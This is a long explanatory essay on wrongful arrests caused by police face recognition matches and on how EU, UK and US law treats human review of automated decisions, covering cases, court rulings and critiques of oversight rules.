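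The consultant was therefore an untrained reviewer rather than a witness in any useful sense. She compared a poor picture with six faces, knowing that software had already picked somebody. Her choice repeated the software's comparison, but the detective presented it as separate evidence.

The detective had better evidence available. He could have checked Williams's whereabouts and found that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police had no statements from people who had been in the shop, and no fingerprints or DNA. The detective also believed the thief had stolen from other shops, and the number plate police had from those thefts had no connection to Williams.

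Detroit had no face recognition policy at the time, and the complaint alleges that the detective had never been trained as a detective. Craig, the police chief, said that if police used the technology by itself to identify people, it would be wrong "96 percent of the time". He was estimating rather than citing a measured error rate, but the figure is believable for poor pictures and long candidate lists. A department that expected so many wrong leads had good reason to require more than a second look at the same still image.

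### How a lookalike misleads a witness

A face search also weakens the evidence of real eyewitnesses, whose choices ought to be worth more than the consultant's because they have seen the culprit.

A lineup mixes the suspect with fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. If the suspect is innocent too and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a mistaken witness will pick a filler about five times in six, and the police will know at once that she is wrong. Fitzgerald cites field studies covering 6,734 cases, in which witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time.

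Face recognition removes much of this protection, because the suspect closely resembles the culprit while the fillers may fit only a general description, such as a heavily built man in his forties. If the suspect is innocent, some witnesses who would otherwise have mistakenly picked a filler pick the suspect instead, and each of these mistakes looks like a successful identification. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness errors, makes the same point in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*.

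How much a witness's choice is worth depends on how much likelier she is to pick the suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent:

odds of guilt after her choice = odds before × (chance of picking a guilty suspect ÷ chance of picking an innocent one)

In the lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, people picked an innocent lookalike 8% of the time when software had found him among 500 photographs, and 20% of the time when it had found him among about 24,000. Suppose, using invented figures, that one face match in five is correct and that a witness picks a guilty suspect half the time. If the software had searched the 500 photographs, the witness's choice would raise the chance that the suspect is guilty from 20% to 61%. If it had searched the 24,000, the chance would rise only to 38%, so the man she picked would still probably be innocent.

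Extra witnesses may not help much, because they can all make the same mistake. Fitzgerald gives the example of Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man whom a victim identified in the street. Four more victims then picked him out of police lineups. The first accusation depended on his appearance, as a face recognition match does, although no software was involved.

In all three Detroit cases that Fitzgerald describes, someone picked the wrong person from a set of photographs after the face search. A detective may sincerely believe that such a choice corroborates the match, because it seems to come from a second source.

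### What Detroit agreed to change

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. White (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city would pay him $300,000. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit also agreed that police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match, or solely on a match and a lineup that directly follows it.

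The agreement also bars police from holding such a lineup unless they first have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. This is probably its most useful term. If the rule applied only to arrests, police could still have a mistaken identification on file, and a detective who later found weak further evidence could combine the two to justify an arrest. A witness who has picked the wrong man may also begin to remember his face instead of the culprit's.

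The city must train officers on the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Detroit's own rules, which Fitzgerald summarises, also forbid searches with low-quality images and require police to disclose when the candidate's photograph was taken. Either rule might have stopped the case against Williams, because the software matched a blurred still to the photograph on an expired licence.

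### Evidence that didn't fit

New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 over an incident of public lewdness. The NYPD's Facial Identification Section had searched for the man in a surveillance video and told the detective that it had found no match. A few hours later, she recorded that the section had found a possible match. According to the Legal Aid Society, department records show that the match came from a unit in the Intelligence Division. Anyone who relied on her entry would not have known that the section had found no match and that a different unit had supplied the possible one.

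The first result may have been only weak evidence in his favour, since the second unit could have searched other photographs. Police should have given more weight to the victim's description, which did not fit him. They arrested him anyway, after an identification procedure that the Legal Aid Society calls unduly suggestive.

Police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a lineup. Jacksonville Beach police obtained a warrant with only those two pieces of evidence and arrested him in August 2024, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*.

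Dillon lives in Fort Myers and told police he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the match was the main evidence police used against his alibi. That reverses the value of the evidence, because a face match with a poor picture is a weak reason to think someone was in a particular restaurant, while phone, bank or work records can show where he actually was. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) blames wrongful arrests in Jacksonville on police treating candidate matches as probable cause, the level of evidence American law requires for an arrest.

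Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was looking after four children when police arrested her for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. Accounts of her time in jail differ, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts it at nearly six months. She couldn't pay her bills and lost her home. Dropping a charge after that long undoes little of the harm, so a check that takes a detective an afternoon is worth doing before the arrest.

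The Federation also describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The picture showed a partly hidden face under a hood, and police had no corroborating evidence. Reviewers could have rejected the picture as unusable without comparing it with anyone. In Detroit, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although a reviewer with no skill at comparing faces could have seen from the footage that the suspect was not pregnant.

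### How common are arrests without other evidence?

A Washington Post investigation published in January 2025 examined whether these cases were rare failures by careless officers. It identified 75 American police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were too incomplete to show whether officers had looked for corroboration. Biometric Update reports that 15 of the other 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

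Of the 23 departments with usable records, 15 (65%) had made at least one arrest without corroboration. A department counts even if it made only one such arrest among hundreds, so the share of arrests that lacked corroboration could be much lower. Another 17 departments had poor records. If none of them had made an uncorroborated arrest, the proportion of departments would be 15 of 40, or 38%, and if all of them had, it would be 32 of 40, or 80%. The 35 departments that shared no records could be better or worse than the rest.

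Still, the count makes it hard to blame a few bad detectives. Some officers also wrote up the software's suggestions as facts. The experiments on automation bias offer one explanation, but a detective with many open cases may also stop looking once he has a name.

Most people arrested without corroboration may well have been guilty. The Post found eight known wrongful arrests, which its reporters thought were probably a small sample of the problem. The Federation counted at least nine by March 2026, while the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes a woman as the fourteenth person on its list. Such lists depend on victims finding out that police used face recognition and proving that the match was wrong. Someone who had no alibi or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail is unlikely to appear on them.

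Both the software and the police were at fault in these cases. The software produced the wrong names, and Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project points out that nobody has independently tested its accuracy with the poor pictures and candidate lists that police use. Biometric Update is therefore too generous to the software when it concludes from the Post's findings that the police are usually at fault and the software is not. But the police did have simple ways to keep the wrong leads from becoming wrong arrests.

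### What the judge signing the warrant didn't know

Before an arrest warrant is issued, a judge or magistrate also reviews the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient, but normally sees only what the police choose to include in the application. In Robert Williams's case, the detective mentioned the face match but not that the picture was of poor quality, that the match was to an expired licence, or that the person who chose Williams from the lineup had never seen the thief in person.

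A federal judge in Kentucky considered a similar problem in November 2026. Police had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in the city of Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

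Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition and did not properly verify the suspect's identity. He also alleges that Florence police policy treats a match only as a lead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He asked the court to dismiss the case under qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established when they acted. He argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation.

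New technology can help an officer make this argument, since there may be no earlier case with similar facts. But Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arresting someone based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that the person has committed a crime.

The warrant didn't protect Kilmer either. A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, but not if he deliberately or recklessly left out facts that would have changed the judge's decision. Meredith found "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. So an officer can't always pass responsibility to the judge who approved the arrest.

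Meredith has not found Kilmer liable. On a request for dismissal at this stage, the court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Kilmer can still dispute those facts and can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. Judges elsewhere may find the reasoning persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

The phrase "conclusion by AI" also overstates what the software did. Face recognition cannot show whether anyone committed a crime, and the detective drew that conclusion. If Kilmer had described the result to the judge as a resemblance between two pictures, its weakness would have been easier to see.

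Much will depend on what courts accept as corroboration. Woodruff also sued a Detroit detective, and the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported her against the detective's request for judgment without a trial. A judge dismissed her case in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). An eyewitness had picked Woodruff from a photo lineup, which did not happen to Osorio by his account. That difference may not explain the two results, but it shows that a detective can get around a rule against uncorroborated matches by showing a witness the lookalike's photo and treating the witness's choice as corroboration.

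Officers can also hide the search altogether. The ACLU of Georgia describes a woman, also called Williams, who spent six months in jail because of a false match. It accuses Maryland police of concealing their use of face recognition from the court when they applied for the warrant. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) makes a similar accusation about a search warrant in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026). The detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office where agencies share intelligence. According to NACDL, he knew the result was only a lead, and the search had returned photographs of several people.

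A judge who doesn't know about the face recognition search can't ask how good the picture was or who else was on the list, and defence lawyers face the same difficulty later. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, discusses telling defendants before trial that police identified them by face recognition, and letting experts explain the possible errors to juries. These measures could prevent a wrongful conviction, but they would come too late to prevent the arrest.

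### When a company's system supplies the name

Police don't always run the search themselves. In January 2022 two armed men robbed a Sunglass Hut shop in Houston. A company's face recognition program wrongly matched one of them to Harvey Murphy, using pictures of him from online databases, according to Fan. Murphy was on the other side of the country at the time. Police arrested him when he went to renew his driving licence, and he says he was assaulted in jail, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

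In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system flagged a lorry driver, Jason Killinger, as a "100 percent match" for another man. A police officer arrested him, and he spent 12 hours in custody, according to Futurism. Even a perfect similarity score would not have removed the officer's responsibility to check Killinger's identity, though he may have taken the number as proof.

Police who receive a match from a company may know even less about it than about a match from their own search. They might not know how good the original picture was, how large the gallery was or whether anyone had compared the faces. They may also assume that the company has already checked the match.

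Sometimes shop staff act on a false match without involving the police. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. Its staff confronted customers after false matches, banned some from shops and searched an 11-year-old girl, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The employees had poor pictures and inadequate training, so asking them to check matches more carefully would not have solved much.

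In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, held Rite Aid responsible, banning it from using face recognition in its shops for five years and criticising it for not putting proper safeguards in place first. It also noted that false matches were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The regulator could examine the choice of shops, the pictures and the training together, whereas a lawsuit over one customer might have concentrated on what one employee saw.

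### When the reviewer is right, or has no say

A reviewer's correction doesn't help if the people responding to the alert miss it. In October 2025 a gun detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, reportedly flagged a student's crisp packet as a weapon. School security staff reviewed the picture and cancelled the alert. But the principal had reportedly missed the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student.

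The reviewers correctly recognised the alert as false, but the cancellation was sent separately from the alert, and the people who responded had received only the alert. A safer system would wait for the reviewer before alerting anyone else, though that could delay the response by vital seconds if the gun were real. The system could also send the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert and require them to acknowledge it.

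US immigration officers have a phone app that scans a person's face and searches government records for a match. Officials reportedly told a member of Congress that officers could treat the app's result as definitive, even if a birth certificate showed that the person was a US citizen. Police rules, by contrast, usually require other evidence to support a match.

An officer following that rule could look carefully at both faces, read the birth certificate and still detain a citizen. Documents can be forged or borrowed, so when one conflicts with a match, the officer should find out which is wrong. The Federation warns that a mistake could lead to an American citizen being wrongfully detained or deported.

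### Who has to answer for the mistake?

In the American cases, responsibility has mostly fallen on the police officers who acted on the match and the public bodies that employed them.

| Case | Who faced the claim or order | Outcome or latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | Detective, police chief and city of Detroit | City paid $300,000 and changed its rules |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit detective | Judge dismissed the case |
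| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence detective | Judge let the case proceed |
| Jason Killinger | Reno officer, then the city as well | Judge allowed the claim against the city |
| Robert Dillon | City of Jacksonville Beach, two individuals and the Jacksonville sheriff | Lawsuit filed in 2026 |
| Rite Aid customers | Rite Aid | Five-year ban on face recognition in its shops |

One advantage of suing an officer is that the claimant can point to a specific decision and ask what the officer knew, what he left out and whether he broke department policy. But the officer may have immunity, and blaming him alone can leave the system that produced the mistake unchanged. If a detective was never told that a match is only a lead, his department is partly responsible for the mistake.

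A city does not get qualified immunity, but it isn't automatically liable for its officers' mistakes under federal civil rights law either. The claimant has to show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. That requirement explains the headline of Burt (2026), *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, and why Robert Williams's lawyers worked so hard to show that Detroit had no face recognition policy and hadn't trained its detective.

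A written policy can therefore change who is blamed. In Florence, the rule that a match is only a lead helps Osorio argue that Kilmer should have known better. If the city were sued, it could also use the rule to argue that the mistake was Kilmer's alone. A city shouldn't get much credit for a rule it never taught or enforced, and an audit of past arrests would help show whether Florence had taught or enforced this one.

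Responsibility is harder to assign when one agency runs the search and another makes the arrest. Dillon's lawyers sued both the sheriff whose employee ran the search and the city whose police arrested him. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) also named the sheriff of Pinellas County, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) leaves him out. Robert Williams's amended complaint did not name the Michigan State Police as a defendant, although they had run the search that returned his photograph.

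The table does not include the makers of the software. Robert Williams did not sue DataWorks, which supplied Detroit's system, or Rank One, one of the two suppliers that DataWorks recommended. His complaint does discuss DataWorks, and it cites tests in which Rank One's algorithms misidentified Black people far more often than white people. DataWorks had told Detroit that some pictures might be "unsearchable" unless someone corrected the angle and lighting.

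The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group's draft guidance would attach a disclaimer to every lead, stating that it is not a positive identification and that police must investigate further. This is good advice for detectives, but it also creates a written record that makes it easier for the software vendor to argue that a detective who ignored the disclaimer misused its product.

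## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Detectives can ignore a disclaimer that a match is only a lead. Lawmakers have tried several ways to make them check it. European data protection law restricts decisions that nobody has reviewed, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight outright, and normally requires two people for face identification. Some American states limit what police may do with a match even after a person has confirmed it.

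### Decisions that nobody reviewed

In 1978 France barred its courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, and in 1995 the EU extended the idea to other decisions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds companies and most public bodies, but not police investigating crimes, who have their own rule.

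Article 22 allows such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses biometric data that identifies someone, such as a face template, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A shop can hardly get explicit consent from everyone who walks in, so a system that banned customers without human involvement would need such a law.

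A person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that involvement is meaningful. Rijo quotes 2017 guidelines in which European regulators say that "a token review" is not enough. A guard who approves every alert without looking therefore doesn't take the shop's decisions outside Article 22.

If the guard does look, the customer loses some protection. When an automated decision relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, contest the outcome and ask how the system works. These rights apply only to decisions covered by Article 22, so they no longer apply once a reviewer takes the decision outside it. The law in effect treats the reviewer as a substitute for these rights, even though an attentive reviewer may still miss many false matches.

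Regulators can prove a violation more easily when no person reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its systems had automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal. If Uber had paid staff to click through the suspensions, the authority would have had to show that their review was a formality. It would probably have needed records of how long staff spent on their reviews and how often they disagreed with the system.

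The police rule is Article 11 of a separate EU directive, 2016/680. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Consent alone can't justify the decision, which makes sense because few people can freely refuse a police officer. The rule does little to restrict a camera van whose officers really decide whom to stop.

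### Can an alert be the decision?

An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final step to somebody else. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It said that its clients made the actual decisions.

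The court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The court found that SCHUFA's score could meet all three conditions if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules for automated decisions. The bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated and generally couldn't explain.

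The closest equivalent in face recognition is a company that runs a watchlist for many shops and sends an alert when a listed person walks in. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, so a match above a threshold could probably qualify too. Being excluded from the only supermarket in town is arguably a significant effect, but being watched by a guard probably isn't. If guards eject nearly everyone the system flags, the law could treat the company as making the decision, even though a shop employee removes the person.

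The comparison isn't perfect, because SCHUFA's software calculated a judgement about the woman's reliability, whereas face recognition only suggests who somebody is. A person usually decided to put the customer on the watchlist, perhaps after viewing footage of a theft, so the company could argue that the ban rests on that human judgement. That argument is much weaker after a false match, because nobody decided to ban the customer whom the guard ejects.

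The SCHUFA ruling fits police alerts less well. It interprets the GDPR rather than the police directive, though the wording of the two laws is similar enough that a court could apply the same reasoning. In the Metropolitan Police trials that Fussey and Murray watched, operators rejected 16 of 42 matches, which is too many to say that they almost always followed the software. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the SCHUFA result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. A court would need similar evidence about how people use the alerts they receive from a particular system.

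A high rate of agreement would not show that an operator is checking the images. A skilled operator who accepts 95% of true alerts and 5% of false ones would accept about 18 of the 35 alerts (51%) in the imaginary crowd, where 18 are true and 17 are false. If each arrest in Croydon followed its own alert, 173 alerts there were true and one was false. An equally careful operator would accept about 164 of those 174 (94%). Someone who never looked at the images would accept all of them. To tell the two operators apart, a court would need to know what they do with false matches, and Croydon had only one in six months.

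### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The person affected has to notice the mistake and object, as with appeals against traffic fines.

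Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance* points out that stricter limits still apply to sensitive categories of data. These include biometric data used to identify people, so a shop can't simply let face recognition decide whom to ban. A car park that fines drivers by reading their number plates has more freedom, because a plate isn't biometric data.

Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set parallel rules for police. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a significant adverse effect and uses sensitive data, police need either the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. The sections don't set out how specific that law must be.

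The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's behaviour or reliability. This factor is more useful for assessing a credit score than a face match, which mainly identifies a person. The Secretary of State can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful. A minister could therefore require reviewers to examine the pictures for a minimum time, or declare a brief check sufficient.

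The more detailed test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If not, that person is only a rubber stamp. The ICO wrote this about the general rules rather than the police ones, but both use the same key phrase.

Some of the arrangements described earlier would fail this test. American immigration officers who must treat an app's result as definitive have no discretion, however carefully they compare the faces. An official who sees a traffic photograph only after the driver appeals cannot influence the penalty before it takes effect. A police operator who can reject a live alert has both authority and discretion, but may not be competent to judge every picture. In Merino and colleagues' experiment, people were guessing when the eyes were only 10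 pixels apart. A reviewer's involvement might therefore be meaningful for some alerts but not others, depending on the camera.

A force also has to identify the right decision to review. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, warns that organisations that identify the wrong decision can misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. If the software reports a match and an officer decides only how to approach the person, nobody has reviewed the identification.

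Police can sometimes carry out the human review after the decision is made. A force can withhold the usual safeguards, including the chance to contest the decision, if, for example, telling the person would harm an investigation or public security. It must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. A later review could be reasonable for a decision that police can easily reverse, but it would do little for someone already in custody.

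The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026 but has not finished it, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the guidance covers an "extremely narrow area", because it addresses only decisions with no meaningful human involvement. This objection is serious for face recognition, because in most of the known wrongful arrests a person made the decision and made it badly.

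### Why a human check didn't satisfy the Court of Appeal

A police force can review every alert and still break equality law, as the Court of Appeal found in 2020 in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged the force's use of live face recognition. He won partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions might discriminate.

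South Wales Police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The lower court had been reassured that an officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but the Court of Appeal found that this review couldn't replace the inquiry the force should have made, because the equality duty concerns what a public body investigates and considers. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify others. English judges have given juries a similar warning about eyewitnesses since the 1970s.

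A simple calculation supports the court. Suppose software wrongly matches 100 people from one group and 10 from another group of the same size. If reviewers accept 21% of the false matches in both groups, as the volunteers did in Edakoth and colleagues' strictest band, about 21 people from the first group and two from the second will face a wrongful stop. Review prevents most of the errors, but the first group still suffers about ten times as many. If the reviewers are also worse at comparing faces from the first group, the gap will grow.

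The court found that the force hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of the data it had used to train the software. The judges thought this understandable but held that it didn't excuse the force, which could not pass its own duty to a supplier.

Mansfield's later tests gave British police forces the kind of evidence that had been missing, but a force that relies on them also has to use settings like the ones he tested. He found no significant difference between groups at thresholds of 0.60 and above, so a force that runs the same software at 0.56 can't rely on that finding.

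### Two people before anyone acts

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines say that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk, so an organisation can't avoid the classification by adding a reviewer.

The most demanding rule is in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*. Nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote systems as those that identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by searching a database. This definition covers a watchlist camera in a stadium but not a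 passport gate or phone lock that only confirms a claimed identity, because the same recital excludes one-to-one checks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Plate readers and gun detectors also fall outside it because they don't identify people by their bodies.

According to a recital quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people the rule requires can come from the same organisation, and one can be the system's operator. The recital also says the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic entries in the system's log can be enough to record their checks. Two colleagues who each clicked "confirm" could therefore leave a record that looks compliant.

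"Separately" could mean that neither reviewer knows the other's answer, or only that each makes their own check. The first reading would prevent more errors, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Even then, two reviewers often make the same mistakes, so the second catches fewer errors than if their mistakes were unrelated.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national parliament can therefore exempt all of the country's police forces, though a force can't exempt itself. As a result, the rule may bind the police, who can put a person in jail, less tightly than private security firms.

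Other duties still apply if a country uses the exception. Makers have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, judging by how the Kent students performed when they knew some labels were wrong.

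For police searches of stored photographs, Article 26 adds that no decision with an adverse legal effect can be based solely on a match. For certain searches, police must also request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request must go to a judicial authority or to an administrative one whose decisions are binding and can be reviewed by a court. Police don't need authorisation to make the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. The search that returned Robert Williams's old licence photograph would probably have qualified for that exemption, since police had footage of the theft and were trying to identify the thief.

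The EU AI Act separately bans live police face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies when a system carries out remote biometric identification, works in real time, covers a publicly accessible space and is used for law enforcement. The ban has applied since February 2025.

The two-person rule and the Article 26 duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The new dates depend on who uses the system and when it came into use.

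| Face identification system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Enters use on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already in private use, then significantly redesigned | After the redesign |
| Already in private use, never significantly redesigned | Never |
| Already in use, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

A company that installs a watchlist camera in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without a second reviewer, though the GDPR would still apply. Software makers update their algorithms often, so how long the company can do this will depend largely on whether a new algorithm counts as a significant change in design.

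### American state laws

The United States has no equivalent national law, but several states have their own rules. Washington's 2020 law on face recognition binds state and local agencies, including police. If an agency uses the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it has to ensure "meaningful human review". The law defines this as review by one or more trained people with the authority to change the decision. One reviewer is enough, whereas the EU normally requires two.

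Washington also requires agencies to test a system under working conditions before they use it for such decisions. Suppliers have to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups. That requirement would have made it harder for the manufacturer in *Bridges* to withhold information from the agency.

Police in Washington can't use a face recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause, though they can combine it with other evidence. This rule may matter more to a suspect than the review requirement. A reviewer who agrees with the software doesn't supply other evidence, because she has only looked at the same two faces. Colorado adopted similar rules on both review and probable cause in 2022, and Maryland has also barred police from relying on a match alone.

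The EU's wording is less clear about whether a reviewer's agreement is enough. Article 26 prohibits decisions based "solely on the output" of the system. An officer who has compared the faces himself might argue that his decision also rests on his own judgement. A stricter court could find that his comparison added no new information. The stricter reading is closer to Washington's rule and would have done more to prevent the American wrongful arrests, most of which involved a person who agreed with the software.

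Neither wording necessarily stops police from counting a witness's choice of the lookalike as other evidence. Detroit's settlement does stop this, but only in Detroit. Where no state law applies, suspects depend on local policies such as the NYPD's and on the Constitution, which the judge in Osorio's case read as forbidding arrests based on an uncorroborated match.

In 2025, California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decisions by businesses. Rijo reports that the duties apply from January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition is more specific than Washington's because it sets out what the reviewer must do as well as what powers they need. The rules cover areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care.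 They don't bind the police, and they probably wouldn't cover a shop that ejects a customer after a false match.

### Do these rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers rely too heavily on human reviewers. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the research suggests people mostly can't do reliably. Reviewers accept wrong answers and overrule correct ones.

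He also objects that the promise of oversight makes a flawed system easier to adopt. An agency that couldn't justify using the software without human review can point to the person checking it. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

The face matching experiments only partly support the first objection. Untrained reviewers caught most of the false matches in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, but people did much worse when the pictures were blurred or when they could see a wrong answer from the software. Whether a reviewer can do the job therefore depends on the pictures and the procedure, and most of these laws hardly mention either.

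The second objection is harder to test. British police chiefs returned to a looser threshold in 2024, with review by a trained officer as the official safeguard. That fits Green's account, but they might have done the same without any promise of review.

The best reply to Green is that police will often use the software whether or not the law requires a reviewer. In the imaginary crowd, an untrained reviewer would cut the wrong stops from 17 to about four, so removing that reviewer because people are unreliable would mean police stopped about 13 more innocent people. A legal duty to review also gives someone wrongfully arrested a specific failure to point to in court.

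Green would keep the reviewer, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works before the public or its representatives decide whether to allow it. He and his critics are comparing the reviewer with different alternatives. Four wrong stops is a good result if the cameras would otherwise run unchecked, but a worse one if the cameras are there because a reviewer was promised. Without the cameras, none of those stops would have happened, though police would also have missed the 12 wanted people whose matches the reviewer correctly approved.

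Green's demand for evidence would be useful in either case, and the EU rules on testing airport X-ray screeners with planted threats give lawmakers a precedent. Article 14(5) requires two competent people to confirm a face match but doesn't specify how many false matches a competent person should catch. A police force could appoint two reviewers who had never taken a face matching test and argue that their training was enough.

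## Is a person being watched if only a machine sees the image?

Rules about competent reviewers help only the people whose pictures reach a reviewer, and most pictures never do. Suppose a woman walks past a police camera van on her way to a clinic. The software turns her face into a template, compares it with 10,000 watchlist photographs, finds no match and deletes the template within a second. No officer sees her picture, and she never learns that the van checked her.

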